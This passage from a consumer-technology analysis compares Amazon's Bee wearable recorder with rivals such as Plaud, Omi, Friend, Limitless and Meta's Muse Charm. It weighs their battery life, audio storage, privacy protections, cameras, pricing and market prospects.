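Eclipse has closer competitors in the $159 Plaud Note and the $189 Note Pro, which are also about the size of a credit card and attach magnetically to a phone. Plaud says the Note can record for up to 30 hours on a charge, and the Note Pro for up to 50 in its power-saving mode. Amazon gives Eclipse's battery life as 21 days but hasn't said how much recording that assumes, so it can't be compared with Plaud's figures.

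Both Plaud models have a vibration sensor as well as ordinary microphones, so they can pick up the other side of a call through the body of the phone. *Plaud Note Pro*, a test by the German university TU Dresden, reports that the device can record both people clearly when the call volume is between 60% and 80%. The device can't record calls taken through headphones, and Eclipse would probably miss them too. Eclipse may not match Plaud on ordinary calls unless it also has a vibration sensor.

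### Is it better to keep the audio?

Plaud users can replay a conversation if they doubt the notes. They could also transcribe it again when speech recognition improves, while Bee users have only the original transcript.

Local storage also lets a Plaud owner leave the phone behind, record a meeting and transfer the file later. Each Plaud recorder has 64 gigabytes, enough for more than 550 hours of uncompressed speech at the quality assumed in the café example. It is unclear whether a Bee wearer can also record without the phone and transfer the file later.

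But a leaked audio file is more dangerous than a leaked transcript, partly because it is harder to deny. Someone who steals a recording can prove who was speaking, play an embarrassing sentence to other people or use the voice to train cloning software.

Plaud promises that it never uses recordings to train AI models and that nobody accesses them without the customer's permission. It encrypts the files in transit and in storage. This protects them from a thief who steals a disk, but not necessarily from Plaud, which could hold the key. Customers can avoid some of the risk by keeping recordings on the device, although the software presumably still has to process a recording somewhere to transcribe it.

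If Bee's design works as Korshakov described, it protects users from the device's maker better than Plaud's more ordinary design does. There is little public evidence that it works that way, however. Plaud has a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines how a company's security controls worked over several months, and Bee has published no comparable findings.

Omi publishes its hardware designs and the code for its apps and servers, so specialists can look for mistakes and a skilled owner could run a private server. Publishing code doesn't prove that Omi's own servers run the same version, which is why Bee uses attestation. According to an older Omi page, one setting stores transcripts only on the phone, but the phone sends audio to transcription services.

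### All day, or only in meetings?

People start a meeting recorder when they expect to need a record of the conversation. This makes it easier to ask for consent, and it avoids most of the television, bus journeys and restaurant noise that confused Bee in Song's test. But people often don't know in advance which conversations will matter. Few would have started a Plaud before the chat with a bartender that later mattered in Siegler's hotel dispute.

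Plaud's growth suggests that many people are content to record only meetings. These users also have a clearer reason to pay, since a salesperson can put a value on an hour of typing saved more easily than on a reminder about a forgotten coffee plan.

Friend also listens all day, but its purpose is companionship. Its original version sent comments as text messages. The version that went on sale in July 2026 replies aloud and costs $249, up from $129. Popa writes that the objections to the first version over privacy and emotional dependence still apply. Friend promises never to release an update that erases the companion's established personality, and Bee's customers might want the same promise.

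On an older page, Omi said that its device recorded everyone and that a feature to record only the owner's voice would arrive "very soon". Bee described a similar feature in 2025 and doesn't appear to have released it either. A recorder's current protections are therefore a better basis for comparison than promised ones.

### Would a camera help?

A transcript is of little use when a colleague points at a drawing and says "move this one over there", but a camera could show what the colleague meant. It could also capture a slide, a medicine label or a name badge, and the badge might help with the speaker labels that Bee sometimes gets wrong.

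Bee has no camera, which T3 singled out as its distinguishing feature when comparing it with the Looki L1, another wearable memory aid. Several other companies have added cameras to their devices. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* reports that the Charm has cameras on the front and back. Omi sells a $299 developer kit for glasses that can record video all day.

Video needs much more power and storage than sound. It also puts bystanders' privacy at greater risk, because a camera can record their faces, screens and children even when nobody speaks. Bee dropped the camera from its prototype to save money, but leaving it out now looks like an advantage for an Amazon product, since many people already distrust the company's microphones.

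### The phone you already own

Recent iPhones can record and transcribe phone calls, and they play an announcement so the other person knows. Google's Pixel phones have a recorder app that transcribes speech on the phone itself. These features may be enough for someone who records two meetings a week.

Apps can summarize conversations without a dedicated recorder. Omi offers its software for phones and Macs without the pendant. TU Dresden found that Plaud would also transcribe and summarize audio files from other sources, so customers could avoid buying its recorder, though Plaud says they need one of its devices for the full experience. For online meetings, Otter and similar services need only a computer. Sacra estimates that Otter's recurring revenue was $100 million in March 2025, so software alone can support a business about as large as Plaud's subscription business was in June 2026.

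A dedicated device is still more convenient than a phone for frequent use because it has its own battery, and the owner can start it with one button instead of unlocking a phone and opening an app. But other people are more likely to notice a phone on the table than a wristband under a sleeve. Anyone considering Bee mainly for work could first record a few meetings with a phone and see whether they read the notes.

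### What Bee learned from Humane and Rabbit

Humane's AI Pin and Rabbit's R1 were the best-known AI gadgets before this group of recorders. Humane wanted people to use its pin for many of the things they did with a phone. The pin cost $699 at launch and later $499, and it used a laser to project its display onto the wearer's hand. Humane later sold itself to HP. Rabbit's R1 attracted attention in demonstrations, but T3 wrote that neither product delivered on the hype.

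Siegler thinks the AI Pin failed because it was about ten times too complicated, and that the R1 offered little beyond a good demonstration. Price probably contributed too. Both devices also competed with phones at tasks phones already did quickly and reliably.

Bee avoids competing with phones by listening for hours, which phones do badly, and leaving the screen and the answers to the phone. Its mistakes also matter less than a voice assistant's, because a wearer can skip a poor summary, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer has wasted time waiting for it.

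Amazon could still lose this advantage. Bee now drafts emails, connects to Alexa+ and suggests products, and each addition makes it more like the assistants that disappointed people. Its basic note-taking should remain useful even if customers ignore the other features.

### What happened to Limitless

A simple design doesn't guarantee that a product will last. Siegler considered Limitless perhaps the most promising of Bee's predecessors, but it stopped selling its pendant on 5 December 2025, when it announced that Meta was buying the company.

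Siroker promised in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* that existing customers would get free unlimited use and support throughout 2026. It is unclear whether the pendants will work after that. Customers in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil, China, Israel, South Korea and Turkey instead lost the service immediately and had two weeks to download their data before Limitless deleted it.

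Amazon has treated Bee's early customers better so far, but they depend on one company's servers just as Limitless owners do, so exporting important notes every few months is sensible.

Shortly after the Limitless sale, Asplund argued that the AI pendant market had collapsed and that glasses and earbuds would take over pendants' functions. The evidence since then is mixed. Friend, which Asplund had said was moving into software, returned with new hardware. Amazon released two more standalone recorders, and Meta chose to make the Charm.

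However, Plaud's latest product, the Plaud One, supports the prediction. Romero (2026) reported on it in August in *Plaud's new AI recorder is a pair of earbuds*. It combines a recorder, an AI agent and earphones, and Plaud plans a limited release in Japan in 2026 at 44,000 yen, according to ケータイ Watch's *PLAUDから“一台三役”のAIボイスレコーダー「Plaud One」が数量限定発売へ* (2026). Earbuds are attractive to a company like Plaud because they can capture the headphone calls that its card-shaped recorders miss.

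### What other large companies are planning

**Meta** is the furthest along. On 2 December 2026, TechSpot reported that Meta was taking US orders for the Charm, which would reach the company's shops the next day. The device has its own 5G connection and needs a phone only for set-up. Its agent can manage a calendar and buy things with the owner's approval. Meta hasn't said how long it keeps audio from meetings, which is surprising because it advertises the device as a note-taker. The Charm is four times the price of Frontier, so it will probably appeal more to people who want an agent than to those who just want notes.

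**OpenAI** is working on a device with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. *OpenAI's ring-shaped smart speaker will reportedly cost between $300 and $400* (Washenko, 2026) gives the most specific account of its shape and price, but OpenAI could change both. *Friend's Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI's Screenless Future a Voice* (PYMNTS, 2026) also treats the plans as rumors. A smart speaker would compete more directly with Amazon's Echo than with Bee.

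**Apple** may become Bee's most serious competitor. One commentator, Siegler, writes that an upcoming Apple Watch feature sounds "very similar" to Bee. If so, people who already wear the watch would have little reason to wear a second band. Siegler also notes that Apple has faced a backlash over unreleased products that listen or watch.

**Google** does not seem to have announced a dedicated conversation recorder as of early December 2026. It has been developing smart glasses that run its Gemini assistant, and it could add all-day notes to the glasses or to its Pixel phones without selling a new device.

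### Can Amazon catch up?

Price is Amazon's clearest advantage. If the Frontier had Plaud's estimated margin, Amazon would keep only about $19 per device after manufacturing costs. A startup would struggle to pay for customer support and servers out of that, but Amazon can afford to earn little on the hardware while it gains users. The low price also makes Bee easier to buy on impulse, as Siegler did, than a $299 Charm.

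The links to Alexa+ and Amazon's store are less persuasive. Rao writes that Amazon hopes they will convince people to choose Bee in a crowded market. The links could help at home, where many customers already have an Echo. At work, Plaud's connections to Slack, Notion and Salesforce are likely to be more useful than shopping suggestions. Plaud also lets customers use their notes in ChatGPT and Claude, so it matters less that Plaud has no famous assistant of its own.

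Plaud is far ahead of Bee among employers. CoRRiENTE reports that more than 16,000 companies and other organizations in Japan use Plaud's products. In June 2026, Plaud introduced a team service that lets a company share recordings, set how long it keeps them and manage access through employees' work accounts. Neither of Bee's plans includes anything similar, and its new devices are sold only in Amazon's US store.

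Distrust is harder to measure, but Siegler suspects that Amazon has promoted Bee quietly because it expects people to object to a device that hears all their conversations. Amazon's encryption addresses part of that concern well, but it takes longer to explain than the concern itself. Meta has a similar problem. According to a TechSpot headline, it suspended sharing in Muse after sensitive documents turned up in shared chats. Customers who reject Amazon over privacy are unlikely to choose Meta instead, so a smaller company such as Plaud or Omi may benefit.

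The subscription weakens Amazon's price advantage most for occasional users, who pay for unlimited storage and daily insights just to get a transcript. A cheaper plan with transcripts and to-dos would compete better with Plaud's free 300 minutes.

Amazon is late to meeting notes but not to all-day notes. Bee showed its first device at CES in January 2025, and neither OpenAI nor Apple has released a rival yet. This timing matters because people become less likely to switch once they have years of conversations in one app. Amazon's best opportunity is probably with people who have never owned a recorder and want help with everyday life, because Plaud's customers already have a product that does most of what they need at work.
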